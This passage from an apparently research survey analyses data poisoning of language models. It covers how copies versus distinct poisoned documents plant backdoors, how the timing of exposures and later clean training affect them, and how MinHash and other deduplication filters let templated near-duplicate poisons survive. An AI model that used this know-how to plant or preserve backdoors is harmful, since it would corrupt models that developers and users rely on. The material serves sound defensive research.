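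Above about 1,300 exposures, the shift levelled off at 18 to 21 points. More copies seem to stop increasing the shift at some point, but the table is not enough to tell whether the model had learned all it could from 40 texts or whether this kind of test has a natural upper limit. The poisoned models still preferred the attacker's company in less than three-quarters of cases, so a larger effect was possible. Filling the 0.1% budget with 4,000 different pairs would distinguish between these explanations.

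Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept 4% and 14%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the number of exposures per pair from 260 to 26,000 increased the shift remaining after fine-tuning only from 2.3 points to 2.6. The retention results of O'Neill and colleagues give little reason to expect that more varied text would have made the shift last longer.

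## A simple model of repeated and distinct documents

Copies did almost as well as varied texts in some of these experiments and far worse in others. A short calculation can produce both results by replacing the network with a linear model, which multiplies each feature of a document by a weight and adds up the products. This is only an illustration, and its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not taken from any experiment.

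### Splitting the credit between trigger and context

Suppose every poisoned document has two features, a trigger and a context. The trigger has strength *t* and is the same in every document. The context represents the rest of the wording, has strength *c*, and is different in each distinct document. The model's output on a document is *t* times the trigger's weight plus *c* times the weight of that document's context. An output of 1 means the full payload, and 0 means no payload.

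All weights start at zero. At each exposure, gradient descent reduces half the squared error, ½(1 − output)². It changes each weight by the feature's strength times the remaining error times a step size *h*. This raises the trigger's part of the output by *ht*² times the error, and the context's part by *hc*² times the error. The trigger therefore accounts for *t*²/(*t*² + *c*²) of the increase in output at every exposure.

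The attacker wants a response to the trigger in a new context, whose weight is still zero. Every distinct poisoned document is an exercise in exactly this, because its context is new too. Each exposure multiplies the error on the next new document by 1 − *ht*², so after *k* distinct documents the response is

1 − (1 − *ht*²)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If the model sees one document *k* times instead, the weight of its context grows as well and helps to fit it. The error on that document shrinks faster, by a factor of 1 − *h*(*t*² + *c*²) per exposure, but the trigger gets only its fraction of the credit. In a new context, the response is

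[*t*²/(*t*² + *c*²)] [1 − (1 − *h*(*t*² + *c*²))<sup>*k*</sup>].

The second bracket alone is the output for the repeated document in its own context, which corresponds to recitation.

The table uses *t* = 1, *c* = 3 and *h* = 0.01, so the trigger gets a tenth of the credit.

| Exposures | Distinct documents, response in a new context | One document, response in a new context | One document, response in its own context |
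|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.344 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.065 | 0.651 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.099 | 0.995 |
| 250 | 0.919 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

Repeated and distinct documents have the same effect after one exposure, and the difference is still small after four. By 50 exposures, the model has almost completely fitted the repeated document, so there is almost no error left to learn from, and further copies leave the response in a new context at 0.10. In this simple model, repeating one document any number of times has no more effect than training on 10 or 11 distinct ones.

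Copies therefore add nearly as much as new documents at first, and gradually less as the model fits them. The second copy adds 91% as much as a second distinct document would, and the eighth adds about half as much as an eighth distinct one.

This may partly explain why Chang and colleagues found so little difference between ten copies and ten paraphrases, while Allen-Zhu and Li found such a large one. Ten exposures in very large batches probably left the passages only partly learned. The model trained on each biography 540 times could complete them almost perfectly, so it had nothing more to learn from further copies.

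### A few documents, many times each

An attacker could also repeat a small set of documents. If there are *m* of them and training continues until the model fits them all, the trigger's weight collects credit from every document, while each context's weight collects it from only one. The response in a new context then has a ceiling of

*mt*²/(*mt*² + *c*²).

With the same numbers as before, the ceiling is 0.10 for one document, 0.50 for nine and 0.82 for 40. The last figure illustrates how a model could learn something general from a small set of documents through repetition alone, but it is not a prediction for the 40 question-and-answer pairs that Graf and colleagues used.

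The same model can answer the question of what happens when total exposures *E* stay fixed and the number of distinct documents *D* varies. Suppose the documents come in a new random order on each pass. Let *R* be the ceiling for *D* documents, *q* = 1 − (1 − *ht*²)<sup>*D*</sup> the response after one pass, and *n* = *E*/*D* the number of passes. The average response is then *R*[1 − (1 − *q*/*R*)<sup>*n*</sup>]. For 250 exposures:

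| Distinct documents | Exposures of each | Response in a new context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 125 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.92 |

A relatively small number of distinct documents provides most of the benefit of variety. Fifty documents seen five times each have 88% of the effect of 250 documents seen once each. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues cut 40,000 synthetic documents to 2,000 without weakening the model's belief in plausible claims.

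The number of documents the attacker needs depends on how strong the context is compared with the trigger. Reaching a ceiling of one half takes *c*²/*t*² documents, so with *t* = 1, raising *c* from 3 to 10 raises the number from 9 to 100.

Researchers cannot measure *t* and *c* directly in a real network, but they can measure the cosine similarity between the gradients of two distinct poisons. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it moves the parameters. In the linear model, this similarity is *t*²/(*t*² + *c*²), the same as the ceiling for one repeated document.

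*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured this similarity between 1,000 web documents and altered versions of them, including translations. In weaker models, several kinds of altered version were no more similar to the original than an unrelated English document was. In more capable models, they were consistently more similar. If this holds for poisons with a shared message, one repeated text should teach a capable model more about the message than it teaches a weaker model, and rewording the text should add less. But the paper compared texts with the same meaning, and poisons that share only a trigger may behave differently.

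### What the linear model leaves out

The calculation assumes that no other text uses the repeated document's context. Suppose instead that after every exposure to the poison, the model trains on a clean document with the same context and no payload. The clean document pushes the context's weight back towards zero, so the trigger accounts for more of the payload. After 250 such pairs, the response in a new context is 0.73 instead of 0.10, and with enough training it approaches 1.

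This could be what happened when Clarke and colleagues added ordinary number lists for other users and the model began to associate German with the name Michael. A web corpus contains a lot of text that shares a poisoned page's common words, but it rarely repeats a whole paragraph from the page without the payload. The ceiling for a real page is therefore probably higher than the simple formula implies, by an unknown amount.

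The ceiling is also high when a poison contains little besides its trigger. If *c* equals *t*, one document can reach 0.50, and if *c* is zero, it can reach 1. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough for a backdoor in linear models and in a simple type of neural network, even if the attacker knows none of the clean examples. The proof relies on a poison that points in a direction largely unrelated to the clean data and is strong enough to outweigh them. An attacker who supplies rows of numbers can make one row as large as necessary, but can't scale up a word on a web page in the same way.

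Another limitation of the linear model is that a new document always teaches the trigger at least as much as another copy does. Yet Chang and colleagues found that copies initially raised a model's accuracy on reworded sentences more than paraphrases did. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result in fine-tuning on long worked-out reasoning, where several passes over a smaller dataset can beat one pass over more unique data using the same amount of compute. Perhaps a model sometimes has to learn a text fairly well before it can extract anything general from it, an effect that a linear model can't represent.

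The linear model also has no threshold. Its response rises smoothly from 0.63 after 100 distinct documents to 0.92 after 250, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the gibberish attack failed at 100 and succeeded at 250. The linear model starts with a fixed list of features, but real networks develop their own during training. Real networks can also learn that the payload follows only when the trigger and a particular context occur together, which would make a repeated document even less useful to the attacker. The calculation also leaves out forgetting between exposures.

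### The measured value of repeated data

Developers who are running out of new text have a practical reason to measure how much repeated text helps. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, repeating the whole dataset each time. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss on held-out text only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

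They assumed that each repetition of a dataset keeps a fraction 1 − *δ* of the value of the previous one. If the dataset has *U* unique tokens and the model repeats it *r* times after the first epoch, its effective size is

*D*′ = *U* + (1 − *δ*)*U* + (1 − *δ*)²*U* + … + (1 − *δ*)<sup>*r*</sup>*U*.

For small *δ*, this is close to

*D*′ = *U* + *Ur*\*(1 − e<sup>−*r*/*r*\*</sup>), where *r*\* = (1 − *δ*)/*δ*.

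The repeated document in the linear model follows the same kind of series. Its first exposure adds *ht*² to the response in a new context, and each later one adds 1 − *h*(*t*² + *c*²) times as much as the one before, so *δ* is *h*(*t*² + *c*²), or 0.10 in the worked example. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated *r*\* at about 15.4, which corresponds to a *δ* of about 0.06. By their formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new data, 16 are worth 10.6, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4.

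Later work suggests that *r*\* isn't a constant. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied linear regression, in which a model learns from noisy examples to predict a number. It defined the effective reuse rate *E*(*K*, *N*) as how many times larger a dataset of *N* examples would have to be for one pass to match *K* epochs. (This *E* is a ratio, unlike the *E* for total exposures.) The paper proved that *E*(*K*, *N*) is about *K* when *K* is much smaller than log *N*, and levels off at a value proportional to log *N* when *K* is much larger. If some features are much rarer than others, as some words are, that value can grow faster, as a power of *N*.

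Yan and colleagues then trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. The reuse rate fell to three-quarters of the number of epochs after roughly four to six epochs, with larger datasets taking longer. However, the theory behind the logarithm assumes a constant step size. If the step size shrinks during training, as it usually does in pretraining, the reuse rate has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the dataset.

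*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements, comparing each run on repeated data directly with runs on new data. In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new tokens after four or five epochs when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

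The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues would put that halfway point at about 25 epochs. Part of the gap may be because Chai and Xiong didn't use weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and reduces overfitting. In all three sets of results, though, the first few repetitions of a whole dataset are worth almost as much as new data.

### Why these formulas can't price one poison

The effective-data formula describes loss on ordinary text, averaged over everything a model learns from a corpus. The 250 gibberish documents were such a small share of the training data that learning the backdoor would barely change that average. The formula's result that 250 exposures to one page are worth about 16 distinct documents therefore can't be assumed to hold for a poisoned page.

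The average also mixes lessons that depend on repetition to very different degrees. The same grammar appears in many documents, so repeating one of them matters little, but an odd trigger may appear on only one page. In the linear model, these lessons would have different values of *t* and *c*, and therefore different ceilings.

The effect of dataset size may not carry over either. Yan and colleagues found that larger datasets tolerate more repetition, but in the linear model of a poison, larger sets gain less from repetition per document. Repeating one document without limit does as much as about ten distinct documents, while repeating 40 does as much as about 170, or about four for each original. Larger sets gain less because the response can't exceed 1 and they get much of the way there in a single pass.

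Repeating part of a corpus also differs from repeating all of it. When Chai and Xiong mixed a repeated subset into new data, the formula they had fitted to whole-corpus repetition overstated the extra loss about fourfold. One of their comparisons resembles the choice between copies and distinct poisons. It used two sets of runs with the same number of unique tokens and the same number of extra exposures. In one set, half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model saw twice, and in the other, a third came from a smaller subset that it saw four times. Concentrating the repeats in the smaller subset raised the loss by 0.004 bits per byte, a small difference but in the direction the linear model predicts. This loss was measured on ordinary text, so the result doesn't show how much concentrating the repeats would weaken a trigger.

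The formulas are least reliable when repetition is heavy, which is the case that matters most for a poisoned document copied many times. Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which extra epochs made a model worse, because the loss their formula predicts can level off but not rise. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss starts to rise when a model is trained on the same dataset too many times, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

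In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) got a better fit by treating repeated tokens as new and adding a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is *PrN*/*U*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *P* is a constant they estimate from the runs. It therefore grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique data. Strong weight decay lowered *P* by about 70%, so even for ordinary text the penalty for repetition depends heavily on the training settings.

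### Harm from a small repeated fraction

Repeating a small part of the training data can reduce a model's overall performance. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% came from a small repeated subset. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times reduced the performance of a model with 800 million parameters to about that of a model half its size.

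The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a large subset repeated a few times is too big to memorize, while a tiny one repeated thousands of times takes up little of the model's capacity. In between, the model can memorize the subset, but doing so uses a lot of its capacity.

They illustrate the trade-off with rough figures. The loss is about 2.0 for an 800-million-parameter model and 2.2 for a model half that size. If the larger model memorized the repeated 10% of its data perfectly but did only as well as the smaller one on the rest, its average loss would be 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. This is slightly lower than 2.0, so training can favour memorization even when it greatly reduces general ability.

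Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reran the test with modern training budgets, again drawing 10% of the tokens from a repeated pool. At the most harmful number of repeats, their largest model, with 344 million parameters, only matched a model trained without repetition on two-thirds of the computing power. The most harmful number fell from about 1,400 for a 34-million-parameter model to about 155 for the largest.

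They found the same peak in a linear regression that lacks some of the features that affect the answer. The missing features leave part of each example's answer unexplained. These parts tend to cancel out across independent examples, but every copy of an example has the same unexplained part, so the regression fits it as if it were a real pattern. The resulting variance grows with the square of the number of copies. The linear model of a poison leaves out this harm because its two features explain the payload completely.

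A poison is usually far too small to do such damage. If the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had memorized all 250 documents perfectly, its average loss would have fallen by only about three millionths, assuming a loss of 2.0 on those tokens. Training would therefore have almost no tendency to favor memorizing them at the expense of other text. Even the heaviest dose that Graf and colleagues used repeated only about 2,000 tokens of text about 26,000 times. Extending the trend that Chudnovsky and colleagues found would put the most damaging repeat count for a model of that size at around 40. A developer therefore can't count on a drop in general performance to reveal a heavily copied poison.

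## Copies in one pass, copies across epochs, and forgetting

The linear model ignores when each exposure happens. In a real run, the timing affects how many separate steps the model takes on the poison, how much clean text it trains on in between, and how high the learning rate is each time. Suppose a run lasts 1.5 million steps and the model sees one poisoned page ten times:

| Schedule | Steps that include the page | Average clean training between exposures | Learning rate |
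|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies in one batch | 1 | None | Same for all ten |
| Ten copies scattered through one pass | 10 | About 150,000 steps | Different for each |
| One copy, ten epochs of 150,000 steps | 10 | About 150,000 steps | Different for each |

For the poisoned page, scattering ten copies through one pass is almost the same as keeping one copy for ten short epochs. The epochs also repeat the clean data, and they space the exposures more evenly because each epoch contains exactly one. If the developer instead adds epochs by training for longer, ten epochs of 1.5 million steps each would put ten times as much clean training between exposures.

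### Crowded batches

Souly and colleagues used the language-switching backdoor in Pythia to test the effect of crowding poisoned sequences together. Each batch held 1,024 sequences. A poisoned batch had poison in 10%, 25% or 50% of its sequences, and poisoned batches came every step, every second step or every fifth step.

At a given density of poisons within a batch, the backdoor needed the same number of poisons however far apart the poisoned batches were. With denser batches, it needed slightly fewer steps but more poisons in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poison, but they leave this explanation for further investigation. They expect the effect to matter little in realistic attacks.

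The linear model doesn't predict that concentrating poison in a batch weakens its effect. In the worked example, ten distinct documents in one step raise the response in a new context to 0.100, compared with 0.096 when they come one at a time. The optimizer may explain the discrepancy. Pythia's developers used Adam, which adjusts the size of each step to the recent size of the gradients, so five times as much poison in a batch probably moves the parameters less than five times as far.

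The spacing result covers only short gaps, since at most four clean steps separated the poisoned batches. If 250 poisons are scattered through 1.5 million steps, the average gap is 6,000 steps. The poisons in the experiment also differed from one another, so it doesn't show how close spacing affects identical copies.

### How quickly models forget copies

The best evidence on longer gaps concerns test questions that leak into training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on web text that included questions and answers from seven benchmarks. Each question appeared between 4 and 144 times. They measured the effect of contamination as the difference in accuracy between these questions and others the models had never seen.

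When a 124-million-parameter model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, 12 copies scattered through the data raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. The same number of copies had no detectable effect when the model trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

To test whether forgetting was responsible, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies into the second unit and then continued training on clean text. Even questions with four copies still had an advantage after one unit of clean text, but after five units, even 144 copies no longer improved accuracy.

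Larger models forget more slowly. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions into OLMo-7B's training four times, which raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. Another 25,000 steps of ordinary pretraining removed 87% of that gain, leaving about two points. The 1-billion-parameter version forgot about six times as fast.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the test in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, as one of ten experiments in a single training run of 210 billion tokens. The model again forgot most of the contamination. The effects of 4 and 144 copies were still statistically significant after five clean units, but the effects of the numbers in between were not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed in some way other than the number of copies, which could also account for part of the result for 144 copies.

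Copies scattered through training or repeated across epochs seem to work better than a single burst, even one at the end of training. Bordt and colleagues found that models tended to overfit more to questions that recurred throughout training than to questions they saw near the end.

### The weight of an early exposure

Part of the forgetting comes from the optimizer. With AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, each step multiplies the model's parameters by 1 − *λη*, where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the weight decay setting. By step *T*, a change made at step *s* has shrunk to the fraction

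(1 − *λη*<sub>*s*+1</sub>)(1 − *λη*<sub>*s*+2</sub>) … (1 − *λη*<sub>*T*</sub>).

If *λ* is 0.1 and *η* stays at 0.0003, about 5% of the change is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget faster than this, so the formula gives an upper limit on how much survives. Their analysis of training settings indicates that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the beginning of training.

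The learning rate usually falls during training, so a late exposure has a weaker initial effect but also less time to fade. An exposure's final weight is roughly the learning rate when it occurs multiplied by the fraction above. If the learning rate falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, an exposure 42% of the way through has the most weight, about 1.6 times as much as one at the start and 3.6 times as much as one at the 90% mark. In a run of a million steps, the point of greatest weight moves to 82%, and an exposure at the start has almost no weight. Real forgetting is faster than this estimate assumes, so the point of greatest weight is probably later still.

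There is some direct evidence that later exposures have more influence on the finished model. Bordt and Pawelczyk added faint random noise to a model's internal representation of some training texts at regular intervals, then tested whether they could detect the noise's influence on the finished model. The later they added the noise, the easier its influence was to detect.

### Texts that seem forgotten

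A model can stop reproducing a text and later reproduce it again. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked sequences that Pythia-1B and Amber-7B had apparently seen only once. They prompted each model with 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the actual next 64 tokens.

The number of edits went up and down for individual sequences, with no overall trend across the saved versions of the models. It should have kept rising if later training gradually erased these memories. Pythia could not reproduce some sequences after 10,000 steps but could again by step 19,000. Adding random noise to the parameters could also bring sequences back. Duan and colleagues conclude that the memories had remained in the parameters and that further training had only hidden them.

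Some of these sequences may not have been unique. The repeat filter removed only sequences that shared a run of at least 30 tokens with other training text, so near-duplicates that differed at least once in every 30 tokens could remain. One published example is a chatbot's Spanish notice about where to get help with the Ubuntu operating system. Later versions of the model completed it with phrases that were not in the original, probably because they had been trained on other versions of the notice.

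Even so, the results are compatible with rapid forgetting. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a model's predictions for a batch improve sharply right after it trains on that batch, and that much of the improvement then disappears. Duan and colleagues may have started measuring after most of this forgetting had happened. Their model never memorized most of the sequences, so a stable average doesn't show that it retains a typical text.

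A backdoor might also seem to disappear and then return, so testing only the final version of a model could miss it. Duan and colleagues studied memorized passages rather than backdoors, and the two may behave differently.

### Clean training after a backdoor

Souly and colleagues also measured how clean pretraining affects a backdoor after it has formed. They poisoned Pythia on three schedules, varying the density and spacing of poisoned batches, until the attack worked almost every time. They then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. Each backdoor weakened at a different rate. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which schedule makes a backdoor last longer, because they have only three data points.

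In another test, Souly and colleagues trained three Pythia checkpoints, saved about 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through pretraining, on entirely poisoned batches. With the same low learning rate for each, all three had learned the backdoor well by the end of four batches, or 4,096 poisoned sequences. The original learning rates gave roughly the same result, with more noise in the earliest checkpoint. So the stage of training made little difference to how easily the model learned the backdoor, although it determines how much clean training follows.

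They then poisoned the latest version with five such batches and trained it on clean data for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. If this continued, going from 1,000 clean steps to 100,000 would lower the success rate only as much as going from 10 to 1,000. But weight decay alone would eventually make it fall faster, so it isn't safe to extrapolate that far.

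The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. The poisoned batches had caused the model to switch to German after some strings that only resembled the trigger, but the model soon stopped doing this once clean training began. A backdoor planted early in training could therefore be weaker but also harder to notice by accident.

Souly and colleagues compared placements more directly in fine-tuning, with the Llama model that complied with harmful requests after a trigger. Scattering the poisoned examples through the data worked best. When they all came first, later clean examples removed most of the effect, and the success rate was near zero after 100,000 clean examples. Putting them last worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. If the learning rate declined to zero, the final steps were too small for the model to learn the backdoor.

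A short period of clean fine-tuning may weaken an attack much less. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, ten of which promoted a product or a fictional textbook. Three further epochs on clean examples lowered the attack success rate only from 81% to 80%. Those epochs included about 3,000 exposures to clean examples, compared with the 100,000 that eliminated the Llama backdoor.

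### Clean data between poisons

The fine-tuning experiments of Clarke and colleagues, in which clean number lists helped a model learn to answer Michael in German, include two comparisons with equal exposures but different numbers of distinct poisons:

| Model and clean data | Distinct poisons | Epochs | Exposures to poison | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 20 clean lists per poison | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 84.0% |
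| Qwen3-8B, 20 clean lists per poison | 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 72.0% and 76.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, no clean lists | 75,000 | 10 | 750,000 | 52% |
| Gemma-3-4B, no clean lists | 15,000 | 50 | 750,000 | 0% |

The Qwen figures are averages of three runs at the end of training, with two separate sets of runs for the repeated data. The Gemma figures are averages of the highest rate each run reached.

Using a tenth as many distinct poisons lowered the success rate by only 7 to 12 points when training included clean data, but using a fifth as many without clean data removed the effect entirely. This fits the linear model, in which clean documents keep a repeated poison's context from receiving most of the learned weight. However, the two comparisons used different models, and Qwen learned almost nothing from poison alone even with 100,000 distinct lists. The smaller sets also contained thousands of poisons,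 so they provide little evidence about copying a single document.

Too much clean data weakened the attack when there were few poisons. In these runs, Clarke and colleagues gave Qwen 500 poisons and varied the number of clean lists, with 128 examples per batch:

| Clean lists | Average poisons per batch | Highest success rate in each of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.5 | 10%, 24% |
| 50,000 | 1.3 | 16%, 16% |
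| 100,000 | 0.64 | 0%, 6% |
| 200,000 | 0.32 | 0%, 2% |

The attack weakened once the average batch contained fewer than one poison. Smaller batches also weakened it. With 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor never appeared in runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64, even though the model took more steps, but it appeared in some runs with larger batches. The results are noisy, though. Three sets of runs with 500 poisons, 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128 averaged 3%, 10% and 21%. With 1,500 poisons, the attack still worked with 400,000 clean lists, even though at most about half of the batches contained a poison.

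One poison per batch can't be a general requirement. If batches were the size of those in *Olmo 3*, even the smallest dataset in the main gibberish experiment would have filled about 1,500 batches, or six for each of the 250 poisons that were enough to create a backdoor. Number lists carry a much fainter signal than gibberish after a trigger, which may be why they need to appear more often.

### An epoch as a unit of dose

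The effect of the extra exposure from each epoch shrinks as the model fits the text. It also depends on the learning rate and on how much clean training follows. Each added epoch includes a full pass of clean data, which can sharpen or weaken the connection with a trigger.

In fine-tuning, extra epochs can make a few poisons much more effective. Chaudhari and colleagues studied an attack whose success rose sharply over the first epochs and levelled off around the third or fourth, after 30 to 40 total exposures to the ten poisons. They did not compare this with 30 or 40 different poisons seen once each. The models' scores on reasoning benchmarks rose over the same epochs, so part of the increase in attack success may have come from learning the reasoning task in general.

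No pretraining experiment has compared the three schedules for a backdoor. Souly and colleagues varied how densely different poisoned documents were packed into short stretches of training, while Bordt and colleagues varied when copied test questions appeared. Bordt and Pawelczyk came close to combining the two in a training run that contained two working backdoors and test questions that appeared only early on, but they spread the poison evenly through the whole run. Confining some of the poison to the early period, as they did with the questions, would have shown how well a backdoor survives the clean training that follows.

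## How deduplication changes the number an attacker needs

Ten copies of a poisoned page lead to ten exposures only if deduplication misses them. Most developers remove repeated text before training, so a model may train on far fewer poisoned texts than an attacker publishes. But many developers then train on the remaining texts more than once, which restores some of the lost exposures.

### Exact copies and repeated passages

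The simplest deduplication method finds identical documents. The software runs each document through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code, and keeps one document per code. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, this finds every exact match but can also delete a document whose code happens to match another's. It misses near-duplicates, since a page with a new date in its header gets a different code.

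A second method removes long passages that appear in more than one document. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* describes a widely used version. The software joins all the documents into one string and builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the string in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Repeated passages end up next to each other, so a single scan finds every passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs twice. The software cuts the passage from one document and leaves the rest of that document in place.

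In C4, such passages made up 7.2% of the tokens. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times, although C4's developers had already removed repeated paragraphs.

Embedding-based removal deletes documents with similar meanings. A model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for documents about similar things. The software groups the embeddings into clusters, compares the documents within each cluster, and deletes those too close to another. This could catch paraphrases that share almost no wording, but it requires running a model on every document, and a threshold loose enough to catch paraphrases would also delete independent articles about the same event. *The FineWeb Datasets* and *Olmo 3* describe only methods that compare wording.

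### MinHash

The usual way to find near-duplicate documents is MinHash. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists it in the data pipelines of GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, among others. The software splits each document into overlapping sequences of, typically, five words or tokens, known as 5-grams. The Jaccard similarity *s* of two documents is the number of different 5-grams they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Calculating this for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash uses a shortcut:

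1. A hash function gives every 5-gram a random-looking number, and the software records the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability *s*, because the smallest number in the pair is equally likely to belong to any of their 5-grams, and the documents agree only if it belongs to a shared one.
2. The software repeats this with many hash functions and divides the resulting numbers into *b* groups of *r*.
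3. If two documents have the same *r* numbers in any group, the software treats them as possible duplicates.

All the numbers in a given group agree with probability *s*<sup>*r*</sup>, so the chance that at least one group matches is

1 − (1 − *s*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup>.

The table gives this chance for three settings. FineWeb's developers used 14 groups of 8 hash functions, and Olmo 3's developers used 26 groups of 11 for web pages. The third setting, from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, uses 9,000 hash functions and has the sharpest cut-off.

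| Jaccard similarity | 14 groups of 8 | 26 groups of 11 | 450 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Two pages that differ in only about 8% of their words, scattered at random, have a similarity of about 0.5, because each changed word alters up to five 5-grams. FineWeb's settings would usually keep both pages, although a near-duplicate this close adds more than half as much to memorization as an exact copy.

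Deduplication removes more pages from large sets of near-duplicates than you would expect from the table, because FineWeb's software also links documents indirectly. If A and B both match C, all three form one cluster, and the software keeps one at random. Suppose 250 pages share a template that supplies two-thirds of the 5-grams on each page. Any two pages have a similarity of 0.5 and a 5% chance of matching. But each page has a similarity of two-thirds to the template, so by the same formula it has a 43% chance of matching the template in at least one group. Pages that match the template in the same group also match each other, so on average roughly 150 of the 250 would remain.

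Some developers check the possible duplicates again before deleting anything. *Olmo 3* describes calculating the exact Jaccard similarity within each cluster, and *Beam Model Technical Report* describes counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions between two documents. These checks protect ordinary pages from accidental deletion, but they would probably keep all 250 templated pages.

### Within each crawl or across all of them

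The number of surviving copies also depends on which documents the software compares. FineWeb's developers had about 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls after basic filtering. Removing near-duplicates across all the crawls left 4 trillion tokens, while removing them only within each crawl left 20 trillion.

They chose the second option because it produced better models. Training on the globally deduplicated data was hardly better than training on data with all its duplicates. In one crawl from 2013, global deduplication deleted 90% of the text, and the 10% it kept was worse than the text it deleted, with more advertisements and keyword lists. *The FineWeb Datasets* suggests that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. A poisoned page that stays online and appears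 once in each crawl would form one of these small clusters.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of articles from state-controlled media that inherits FineWeb's deduplication within crawls, which can leave many copies of an article across crawls. Keeping only the latest version from each web address cut the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million, so each address had about 3.8 copies on average. The number of articles in other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million. Those articles may come from FineWeb2, a multilingual successor whose developers removed duplicates across all crawls, which would explain the difference.

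SlimPajama's developers also compared documents across all their sources. They removed 49.6% of the bytes in RedPajama, an earlier corpus, though this figure includes some documents they deleted for being too short.

### Removing copies, then adding them back

Recent open corpora mostly use global deduplication, but often with gaps. For Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, the developers removed exact duplicates across all 104 crawls, which eliminated about two-thirds of the documents. They then split the rest into 32 parts and removed near-duplicates only within each part. If they assigned documents to parts at random, ten near-duplicates of a page would land in about nine different parts on average, and one would survive in each. A set of 250 would shrink to about 32. A final step removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, but it also worked on separate parts of the corpus, so it would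 cut only some of the text that the survivors share.

Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates thoroughly so they could control repetition themselves. They then repeated the best-rated pages up to seven times, so a poisoned page that looks like good writing could gain more exposures from this repetition than from a few copies that survived deduplication.

*K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a deduplication system in which near-duplicates still increase a document's exposures. The developers compared documents across 99 crawls, kept one from each cluster of near-duplicates, and repeated it according to the cluster's size. A document with two to five duplicates got a weight of 3, one with 101 to 1,000 got 8, and one with more than 1,000 got 10. An attacker who planted 250 near-duplicates would end up with one distinct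 document and about eight exposures.

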